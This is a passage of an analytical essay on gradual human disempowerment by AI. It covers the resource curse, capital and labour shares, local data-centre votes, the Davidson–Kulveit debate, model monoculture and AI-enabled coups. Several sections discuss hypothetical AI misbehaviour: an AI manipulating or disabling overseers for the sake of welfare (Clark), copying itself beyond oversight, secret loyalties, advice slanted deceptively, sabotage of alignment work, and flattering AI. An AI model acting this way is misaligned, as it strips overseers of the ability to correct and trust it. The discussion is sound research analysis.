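This dispute continues, but oil seems more likely to help existing dictators survive than to turn democracies into dictatorships. That weakens the comparison for countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. Norway, for instance, had an established democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it still has both.

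Dictators with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend on welfare to prevent it, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. Oil removed one source of leverage from the people of both countries, but Omanis still had the threat of revolt.

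### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in people either because doing so brings in taxes and profits or because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced human labour would provide income without people, so states and companies would have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or decent wages. Even if parents always preferred human teachers, that wouldn't help much, because someone would still need a reason to fund the school.

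Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil states still need people to run ministries and fill armies, whereas AI might do those jobs too. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. And if surveillance and autonomous weapons made revolt hopeless, a government would have no reason to follow Oman's example.

The comparison with oil states is weaker in other ways. States own most of the world's oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems, and a government gets their profits only by taxing them. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil income frees rulers from depending on citizens only once rulers control it, AI would have the same effect only after taxes on AI companies funded a large part of government budgets. Taxes on all companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.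 Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and remains democratic, so even a much larger share would not necessarily threaten democracy. Oil producers can also sell to wage earners abroad, whereas AI companies would have few ordinary customers in a world without wages. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and the very rich could trade among themselves.

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions make the difference. Haber and Menaldo make the same complaint about comparing countries. The reader also doubted that AI would stop improving at exactly the point where it could do every job but was not yet dangerous in itself. If it kept improving, the incentives would still exist, but they might not have long to operate before the danger from AI itself mattered more.

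### Whether owning capital would be enough

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humanity would not lose economic power as a result. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down towards the price of computing power, because companies can easily make more copies of the systems. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson concedes that wealth would become much more concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital.

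The next table uses invented figures to show what this would mean for different groups. At first the economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital. The richest tenth receive 30 per cent of wages and 70 per cent of capital income, while the poorest half receive 20 per cent of wages and 2 per cent of capital income. AI then doubles output, and wages fall to zero.

| Group | Income before | Income after |
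|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 46.0 | 140 |
| Middle four-tenths | 41.2 | 56 |
| Poorest half | 12.8 | 4 |

The middle group's income rises, but its share of total income falls from 41 to 28 per cent. The poorest half lose more than two-thirds of their income, even though the economy doubles in size. A tax of 4.4 per cent of output would restore what the poorest half lost. The rich could therefore easily afford to help, and the dispute is over whether anything would make them do so.

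In the exchange that followed *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so relying on capital means relying more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. One of Kulveit's coauthors answered that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer, because owners without wages would have the same legal rights as now but much less to fall back on if a government ignored them.

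The same author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Companies can remove that barrier by selling shares to the public, though early investors may by then have taken much of the gain. A participant in the exchange added that the rule restricts AI systems at least as much as people, so it favours the humans who are allowed to invest rather than AI. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. AI advisers might help today's owners choose better investments.

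To stop people from depending on yearly state payments, Davidson suggests that governments give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Alaska's experience suggests that it matters who owns the investments. Since 1982 the state has paid most residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil income. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans had no claim on the fund. Under Davidson's plan each person would own the investments, so a government would have to seize private property, not just cut spending. It could still tax the returns, and people with nothing else to live on would find the tax hard to resist.

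Even if the plan worked, it would protect people's incomes better than their leverage. A shareholder with a millionth of a company can't make it do anything, and the company doesn't need that shareholder's work. Davidson's argument mainly shows that some people would remain powerful, but the rest could still lose the ability to govern themselves.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is falling in the United States, as it might if employers already needed people less. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that the share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947. The official index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by 1.6 per cent over the year to the third quarter. It fell by 0.7 per cent in that quarter alone, which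 implies a share of about 52.4 per cent.

AI can't explain most of the decline since 2000. The index implies that labour's share had already fallen roughly eight of the eleven points, to about 56 per cent, by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), which cites the economist Gregory Daco, attributes the recent gap between pay and profits mostly to older automation, slower hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending.

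The official series covers businesses outside farming, so it doesn't directly contradict the steadier 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues use for the whole economy, but it makes a century of stability less certain. Even so, businesses still pay more than half of what they produce to workers, who could withhold their work. Labour's share is only a rough guide to leverage, since a few workers at a power station can have far more leverage than their pay suggests.

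### The votes on data centres

Explicit control was working well on at least one subject in November 2026. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* that voters favoured limits in 40 of them, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

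Citizens, not elected officials, introduced more than half of these measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a billion-dollar data centre, residents removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after campaigning for a moratorium. The sitting governor, Greg Abbott, had told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt permits, so public anger had some effect before anyone voted. Other cities acted soon after the elections, including Edmond, Oklahoma, which extended its ban on new applications until June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

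These results are evidence against any claim that the public has already lost control of the AI industry. Even a company with enormous resources needs land, water, electricity and a permit, and residents can deny it some of these. Residents also had reasons to act that didn't depend on any theory about AI. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres, and opponents elsewhere cited water and air pollution.

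But voting on where data centres may be built gives residents no say over the decisions that AI systems make inside those centres. A town that bans a data centre can still have its budget drafted by a model running in another state. The votes also can't test Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, which is about what happens to explicit control once implicit control has gone. The towns that voted still have human officials, police and judges, and still depend on residents' taxes.

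A vote can also come too late. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt one there with city permits, and says it has spent more than 42 million dollars. It sued nine days after the vote, arguing that the ban can't undo rights it already holds. Giella reports that Trenton will defend the ban, but if Prologis wins, the ban will stop only later data centres. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, residents opposed a data centre, but planners approved it because the developers had applied before the city tightened its rules.

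## Whether well-behaved AI would keep people in charge

The main objection to the argument's third premise is that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where each handover was leading, have the systems bargain for them, and stop when warned. An honest AI adviser, for example, might have told the residents of Bethlehem to press for tighter rules before the data centre's developers applied.

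### The case that loyal AI would be enough

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the threat either rely on misaligned AI, which doesn't do what the people it works for want, or end with power concentrated among a few people. Davidson thinks everyone could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but guesses that this is "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure comes from rough notes Davidson wrote after a couple of days with the paper.

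In Davidson's scenario, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would lose power only if they kept competing while truthful AI assistants told them that it would end in disaster. They have a selfish reason to stop, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. And because the danger grows slowly, people would understand it better over time and could use powerful AI to respond.

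AI might also be only fairly good at doing what people want. Davidson doubts that this would last, because developers could have millions of AIs work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Fairly well-aligned AIs would make each generation of successors better aligned than the last. Badly aligned AIs might instead sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger. Davidson accepts that AI could remain only fairly well aligned if it neither helped with alignment nor hid its failings.

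Online critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* extended the argument from leaders to everyone else. Each person could have an AI representative, as the paper itself recommends. One critic expects shareholders, directors and officials to ask their AI whether a proposed change would reduce their power, and to vote against it if so. If some organisations drifted out of human control anyway, everyone else could take them to court.

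### Whom an institution's AI serves

In the exchange that followed *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that Davidson hadn't made clear whom the AI would be aligned to. A ministry's AI might put the ministry's needs ahead of the minister's wishes. Suppose a minister wants to close a failing agency, but the ministry's AI works to protect the ministry's budget and targets. It could produce accurate, lawful drafts that all make closure look unwise, and the minister might have no other source of advice.

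Kulveit sees a dilemma for the American government. If its AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic will become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. An AI loyal to the state should also pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much leaders control even now, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution, much as British kings came to do.

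The dilemma may leave out a workable option. Civil servants already answer to ministers on policy, to courts on legality and to auditors on spending, and a law could divide the loyalty of a government's AI in the same way. But ministers, courts and auditors would each need an independent way to tell whether the AI was doing what the law required.

### A representative for everyone

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that loyal personal AI representatives would help somewhat, but expects individuals to lose influence anyway because companies and states would have AI too. Kulveit notes that Ryan Greenblatt recommends such representatives as one of the best approaches. Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's agency, roughly its capacity to pursue goals, while companies and states have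 20 per cent each. If AI doubled what individuals could do and multiplied what companies and states could do by ten, the individuals' share would fall to 23 per cent, leaving them with much less influence despite their greater abilities. If AI increased everyone's agency in the same proportion, the shares wouldn't change.

Kulveit gives two reasons to expect large organisations to gain more than individuals. First, they can pay for more computing power. Someone who sues a big company today faces better lawyers, but a clever opponent can sometimes outwit human lawyers. In future, a cheap AI might face an expensive one that is far more capable. Second, a company's AI systems can share information and follow one strategy, whereas millions of personal AI representatives have different aims and must first agree on a plan. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state committed to strengthening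 its citizens.

It is unclear how often the stronger AI would win. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different ability, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. The advantage probably depends on the dispute. A cheap AI may find every argument that matters about a parking fine, so a better one would add nothing, but a stronger AI would have much more to find in a dispute over a tax treaty. AI representatives might also make it easier for people to organise, since the AIs could compare a million tenants' complaints in an afternoon.

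### Warnings that change nothing

Leaders could carry on despite an accurate warning. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some would accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if their AI then gained full control of everything they had. Those who accepted would have an advantage in the meantime, which would pressure reluctant rivals to do the same. But Davidson expects people with long lives and guaranteed comfort to become more cautious about the future.

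A defender of the paper illustrated this pressure with two teams of people and AI that compete for a week, after which only the more powerful one survives. The first team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The second does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

The critic answers that letting AI make the decisions is fine, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. The owners of a company could let a loyal AI run it and still decide what to do with the money. This arrangement protects their power only if they can tell the AI to do something else and see whether it has obeyed. The example of the two teams also assumes that the weaker one disappears. If both started with equal resources, and the first doubled its resources each year while the second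 increased its own by 80 per cent a year, the second would still have about a quarter of the total after ten years.

Rivals who all want to slow down must also agree on how to share the benefits. Suppose two companies would each get 40 from racing and could share 100 if both held back. Many ways of dividing the 100 would leave both better off, but if one insists on 55 and the other on 50, they will race. Truthful advisers can't settle this, because the companies disagree about what is fair, not about the facts. Davidson thinks a small number of leaders could reach a stable agreement, but also describes a serious obstacle. Before one country's AI could rely on another's promise, it would have to inspect the other's training data and code, and the other country might refuse for fear of revealing secrets.

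An AI that obeys the law might be unable to help with the reform it recommends. One of the paper's authors imagines an AI that tells someone the government needs massive reform, declines to explain how to destabilise it because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. This is more worrying where the law forbids opposition than in a working democracy, where people can lawfully draft bills, found parties and go to court, and the AI could help them.

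Truthful advisers might not be available. Arguing against the post's own conclusion, Davidson imagines companies that know how to make AI truthful but don't sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. In this scenario, governments want AI that justifies their policies, and eventually even the companies' staff have no truthful system to consult. The user ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied lend this some support, since people gave above-average approval to conversations in which they had taken on a false belief. Davidson found the story more convincing than expected but still doesn't consider it a large risk, because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and employees will have strong reasons to want a truthful version.

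### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about how much "solving alignment" includes. Kulveit uses it to mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks people could gradually lose power even with AI like that. Davidson considered this standard and disagreed, so they disagree about more than the definition.

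A person's wants can also conflict. Someone may want to avoid political arguments this year and still have a say in government in 20 years. An AI that always avoids politics respects the first wish but may make the second less likely to come true, while one that keeps raising the subject has decided for the person that the second matters more. Either could be called aligned, so the label doesn't settle which one people should have.

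Davidson and Kulveit disagree more deeply about who controls institutions today. Davidson describes identifiable people who would change course if they knew where it led, while Kulveit describes institutions that shape and constrain their leaders. Robodebt partly supports both views, because a few ministers and senior officials controlled the scheme but continued it despite legal warnings.

Another critic asked for a scenario in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares, rather than with shareholders or dictators. Davidson's most detailed attempt at one involves about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states, and a culture that comes to approve of AI pursuing its own ends, but it relies on AI that is somewhat misaligned. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, is gloomier and calls all the known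 options horrible.

Even if Davidson is right, AI that faithfully served a few dozen leaders would keep only those leaders in charge. To refute the third premise as it applies to the public, critics have to show that ordinary people would also have loyal AI good enough to protect them from organisations with better AI.

### How good an AI must be before people hand over decisions

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when a person should let an AI decide despite doubts about its aims. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the person's, and its reach (the options available to it). They assume that the person and the AI each choose what they expect to be best by their own standards.

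Handing over every possible decision makes sense only under very strict conditions. If the person and the AI have the same aims, the person must totally trust the AI's beliefs: for any quantity *X* and any number *t*, a person who learned that the AI expects *X* to be at least *t* would expect the same. If their aims may differ, the AI must share every preference between options that the person would have after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible decisions is wide enough for any disagreement to matter in at least one of them.

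Handing over particular decisions requires less. Suppose a person thinks rain is as likely as not and lets an AI handle bets on it. The AI puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent, but it is underconfident, since it always rains when the AI says 60 and never when it says 40. On a bet that wins 50 cents if it rains and loses 50 if it doesn't, the AI bets only when it will rain, and gains 25 cents on average. The person alone would average zero. On a bet that wins 10 cents if it rains and loses 90 if it doesn't, the AI always refuses, although anyone who knew that its 60 per cent meant certain rain would accept in that case. But the person would have refused too, so handing over these bets does no harm.

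In other examples, Alice can open a box and take what it contains, or leave it closed and get nothing. The table shows her average result if she decides and if she lets Bob decide for her, calculated directly from the outcomes in the examples. The first row shows the same case as the second, except that Alice and Bob have the same aims.

| Bob's position | Alice decides | Bob decides |
|---|---|---|
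| Knows more, same aims | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Knows more, different aims | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Same knowledge and aims, more boxes | 0.67 | 1.90 |

In the first two rows, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Bob learns one amount that it doesn't contain. When his aims differ from Alice's, he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, and this difference outweighs the benefit of his better information. In the third row, Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach those three and two more good ones. Bob could keep up to 1.23 for himself each time, against Alice's wishes, and she would still gain by using him.

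By this reasoning, a government might sensibly let an imperfect AI issue building permits without letting it run everything. But the calculation covers only one person's gains from the decisions at hand and leaves out shared losses, like those in the example of the hundred agencies. A society could therefore make only handovers that the calculation supports and still lose the ability to reverse any of them.

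### An AI whose goal is human welfare

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI could have reason to weaken a user's power to stop using it at any time, even if its goal were human welfare and its developers had specified that goal correctly.

Suppose an AI's goal is the welfare of everyone on Earth, and a small group of overseers at AI companies and regulators can override the AI. The goal rules out killing everyone. But the overseers may intervene for reasons that have little to do with welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure, and each of those interventions sets the goal back. The AI could therefore advance its goal by misleading the overseers, or by making itself so useful that they wouldn't dare to stop it.

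Clark compares the gain from manipulating the overseers with the harm it does to them. Let *ρ* be the overseers' share of the population, and *μ* the share of an overseer's welfare that manipulation destroys, which is at most 1. *N* is the AI's net gain from manipulation as a share of the most its goal could achieve. The welfare goal by itself deters manipulation only if

*N* ≤ *μρ*

With about 20,000 overseers and 8.1 billion people, *ρ* is roughly 0.0000025. To deter manipulation that gained even a thousandth of the goal, the world would need at least 8.1 million overseers, about 400 times as many. In a town of 10,000 people, 200 of them overseers, *ρ* is 0.02, so an AI that served only the town could be deterred from manipulation that gained up to 2 per cent of the goal.

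The argument assumes that the AI sees no benefit in correction. Suppose its goal is worth 100 to it, and there is a 10 per cent chance that overseers will intervene and reduce that value by 4. Preventing this would gain the AI 0.4 on average, while the harm to the overseers would count for at most 0.00025. But if half of the interventions stopped a mistake and so added 10 instead of subtracting 4, oversight would be worth 0.3 to the AI on average, and it would lose by disabling its overseers. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such an AI. Current systems make plenty of mistakes, so one that judged itself accurately would often have reason to value oversight.

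Clark also assumes that the AI's goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts the harm of manipulation only for the overseers. On some theories of welfare, however, everyone is worse off under a power that nobody can hold to account, so the harm falls on all 8.1 billion people rather than just the few overseers. A goal that prohibited manipulation outright would also prevent the AI from manipulating the overseers. Clark concedes that the argument therefore fails on every well-developed theory that values the autonomy of the governed. A practical worry remains because developers train AI on what they can measure, and self-government is hard to measure.

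Another assumption is that the AI can rank every possible outcome against every other. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so they have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore the chances of an early or late shutdown when choosing what to do. Clark agrees that the argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences like these.

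Even where the assumptions hold, manipulation may not be worthwhile for the AI. It takes effort, it can fail, and it can provoke the intervention that the AI wanted to avoid. The AI also gains little from it if overseers rarely intervene or if the AI makes only a small difference to human welfare. Clark identifies a possible motive but doesn't estimate *N*, and so doesn't show how likely an AI is to act on that motive. Adding overseers wouldn't remove every motive to avoid intervention, since an AI that could copy itself beyond their reach could avoid it without manipulating them.

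An AI that maximises people's welfare may differ from one that does what they want. If people want to keep their power to override it, an AI that does what they want would leave that power alone. Clark's argument is therefore a reason for developers to include people's informed control in the AI's goal. Overseers would struggle to confirm from behaviour alone that developers had succeeded, because they would seldom intervene with either an AI that had earned their trust or one that had deceived them.

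### AI that people can switch off

People could become unable to take their decisions back from AI even with reliable off switches. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a summary of an early draft, describes eight ways this could happen with AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it.

People who can switch an AI off might give up that power because they come to believe it has moral standing, grow attached to it, or fear that a hacker or a fellow board member would switch it off at the wrong time. A law could also give AI systems a right not to be switched off arbitrarily.

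Others might keep their off switches but be unable to use them without serious disruption, because too much of daily life depends on the AI. Competition makes this worse, since a company that stops its AI to correct it may fall behind companies that never do.

Systems could also become harder to stop without anyone intending it. An AI that is indifferent to shutdown may still have goals that interfere with it, and systems that are harder to stop tend to last longer. Suppose 1 per cent of systems are hard to stop, and each year operators shut down and replace a fifth of the others but none of these. After 20 years, about 5 per cent of systems will be hard to stop if the replacements are new designs with the same 1 per cent rate, and about 47 per cent if they are copies of the systems still running. Regular shutdown tests could prevent this increase, provided operators discarded the systems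 that failed.

GideonF accepts that people haven't permanently lost influence while they could still agree to use their switches. The draft's definition of permanent loss, like Sienicki and Sienicki's, concerns influence over civilisation as a whole. One reader asked which civilisation this meant. People might keep control of a smaller, well-supplied society while AI systems ran a larger one, much as a small country can govern itself without directing the world. That would preserve self-government as long as the larger society left the smaller one alone.

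Another reader objected that majorities don't have such direct control now. If most people in a liberal democracy want a company to switch off a particular data centre, they can't reliably make it do so, because the law protects the company. Companies also broke laws, and a few people held a great deal of power, long before AI contributed much to either. The lawsuit over Trenton's data-centre ban shows how limited a majority's control can be.

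A third participant replied that a large majority that cares enough can usually get the law changed. Self-government depends mostly on this slower kind of control, as it does with an independent central bank. If Trenton loses in court, its residents can still campaign for a new state law. They could lose that option too if legislators, officials and judges all came to depend on AI systems so heavily that stopping them would do unacceptable harm, even if each system would shut down on request.

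## How the power given up could gather in a small group

When people give up a decision, someone or something still makes it. The argument's fourth premise is that the power they give up either passes out of human control or gathers in a small group. Chan and colleagues describe both outcomes.

In the first case, separate institutions hand over central functions until AI systems run most of those functions and nobody directs the whole. Regaining control would be difficult. Developers struggle to specify the right goal, and even a system that learned the right goal can behave differently in an unfamiliar setting. Checking individual decisions may not help much, because when a system plans years ahead, a single decision may not reveal the plan it serves.

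Power could also go to what Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade called the "coding elite" in 2021. This group includes developers, executives, investors and engineering professors, who often move between these roles. Burrell and Fourcade argue that its members control the algorithms that modern life depends on and use that control to influence politics. Chan and colleagues expect more agentic AI to strengthen this elite. Industry already produces most large-scale results in machine learning, and making systems bigger is in some ways easier than discovering new methods. More capable systems could also take over work that software couldn't do before, such as running a business or setting economic policy.

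In *How is digitization changing work?*, a colleague of Burrell and Fourcade objects that analysts conclude too quickly from the spread of software that coders rule everyone. The objection is reasonable, since most programmers write what their employers ask for, and a programmer whom AI can replace has little more leverage than a clerk. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that AI companies may replace more and more of their own staff, leaving very few people in charge. The group that holds power may therefore be much smaller than the coding elite, perhaps only the people who decide how the systems behave.

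### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

AI systems could become more powerful without anyone losing power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. When a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich, and the patients become healthy, they all gain power-to. Even power-over can be harmless, as when a basketball coach runs a team with the players' consent and for their benefit. But illegitimate power over people, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers them.

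AI can gain power-to, the ability to achieve goals, without people losing power. Only domination, or power over others, necessarily has a loser. The usual reason to expect AI to gain power is that power-to helps with almost any goal, which doesn't by itself show that people must lose power. Gains in power-to can still harm others if they use up something scarce, such as land or energy, or if someone uses them to dominate people.

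Bales writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the distinction between power-to and power-over also applies to people who control AI. A system that designs better flood defences gives a county more power-to. The supplier gains power over the county only if the county can't easily do without the system. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the supplier would have this power even if it never used it, because being able to control people is enough.

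Bales also describes disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. Rule by one human dictator wouldn't count, since a human would still be shaping events. Chan and colleagues' first outcome is therefore disenfranchisement, while in their second a few people dominate most others, but collective self-government would end in both.

### A thousand officials and one model

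Power can gather in a few suppliers without anyone planning it. A good model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so many offices may each choose sensibly and end up with the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators would, because everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistakes.

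Suppose a thousand officials each decide one similar application a day, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. They make about 50 errors a day, and the chance of 100 or more on a given day is less than one in a hundred million. If they all instead follow one model that has a 5 per cent chance of containing a mistaken rule, the expected number of errors is still 50 a day, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all thousand decisions are wrong every day until someone finds the mistake.

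| Who decides | Expected errors | Chance of at least 500 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand independent officials | 50 | Practically none |
| Ten independent models, each used by 100 officials | 50 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| One model used by all | 50 | 1 in 20 |

The shared model also makes it much easier to change what the officials do. Suppose a minister wants all 1,000 of them to reject applicants from a town that voted for the opposition. If each official has a 99 per cent chance of complying, about ten will refuse, and the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. Any of the ten could tell a court or a newspaper. If changing the model to do the same thing takes five engineers, each as likely to comply as the officials, the chance that none refuses is 95 per cent. If one person can make the change alone, the minister has to persuade only that person.

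A good government could use the same control to correct an unlawful practice in an afternoon, whereas retraining a thousand officials might take months, so sharing a model isn't bad in itself. But it makes the public depend heavily on whoever can change the model. Park's experiment with business advice suggested that the supplier may control much of the model's behavior that the office can't change through its instructions.

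A simpler program may already have had effects on this scale. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Landlords who use the same software to set rents can raise them together without meeting.

### Whether several suppliers would make different mistakes

The second row of the table is based on the assumption that models from different suppliers make errors independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes,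 even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent had none. Not all of these rejections are unfair, because 20 firms with perfect judgment would all reject the same people. But an applicant whom the models undervalue can't count on another firm to judge them more accurately.

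*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, averaging the three forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

Such figures need careful reading because, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows, whether models agree "too much" depends on how independence is defined and which models and questions are included. For example, two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have identical errors without sharing any hidden flaw. Some wrong answers in a multiple-choice test are also more plausible than others, so even independent models would choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. The studies still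 show that an office can't assume that buying from three companies will give it three independent opinions.

Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. But the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and did much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

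People's work may become more alike as they leave more of it to AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of data-science contests, found that AI can make programmers' technical conventions more uniform while their strategies remain varied. The paper predicts that strategies will converge too if people delegate the problem-solving itself. Similarly, officials who use AI only for help with wording may still reach different conclusions from one another, but they probably won't if they ask it to make the decision.

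### Carrying out orders with fewer people

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders have to pay them and convince them that the work is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce would need far fewer people, which would leave fewer who could refuse, delay the work or warn the public.

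*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that by 2030 companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a highly capable system. It describes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, including robots that could replace soldiers. Leaders could dismiss even their closest supporters once such systems did those supporters' work.

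Forethought expects pressure to make government and military AI follow the law, but gives plausible reasons why this could fail. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy military robots, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In some situations, the robots then carry out illegal orders, even if nobody involved was planning a coup when the country bought them.

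### Power received and power seized

In a coup, the plotters break the rules to take power that nobody meant to give them. Forethought describes three ways that AI could make a coup easier. Institutions could openly deploy systems loyal to their leaders, someone could build systems with secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

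Power can also reach a small group without anyone plotting to take it. Suppose the thousand officials' supplier updates its model to shorten the application form, and people with irregular incomes stop qualifying as a result. Parliament never voted for this change. The supplier didn't seize the power to make it, since the offices chose the system, renewed the contract and stopped checking the results. But agreeing to buy a service is different from agreeing to let its supplier make policy, and the applicants agreed to neither.

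Hadshar's fictional scenario lies between the two. In 2029 an American company, Apex, builds AI that can do AI research. The government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security and data systems. When the president later proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the nation, but most of those advisers are weaker versions of the merging companies' models. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council but have no need to.

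Much of Apex's power comes from decisions that others made willingly, but its systems also secretly slant their advice, which is closer to deceit than to receiving power. The story therefore shows how deceit can combine with power given willingly, but not that honest suppliers would end up in charge. Two of Forethought's three routes to a coup require institutions to have already deployed AI widely, so power that a group has received can help it seize more.

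### The industry in late 2026

A small number of companies now reach a large part of humanity. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 3 December that OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide, and more than 100 million paying users. In February it had 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers. According to CTV News, OpenAI has said its models reach more than two million businesses.

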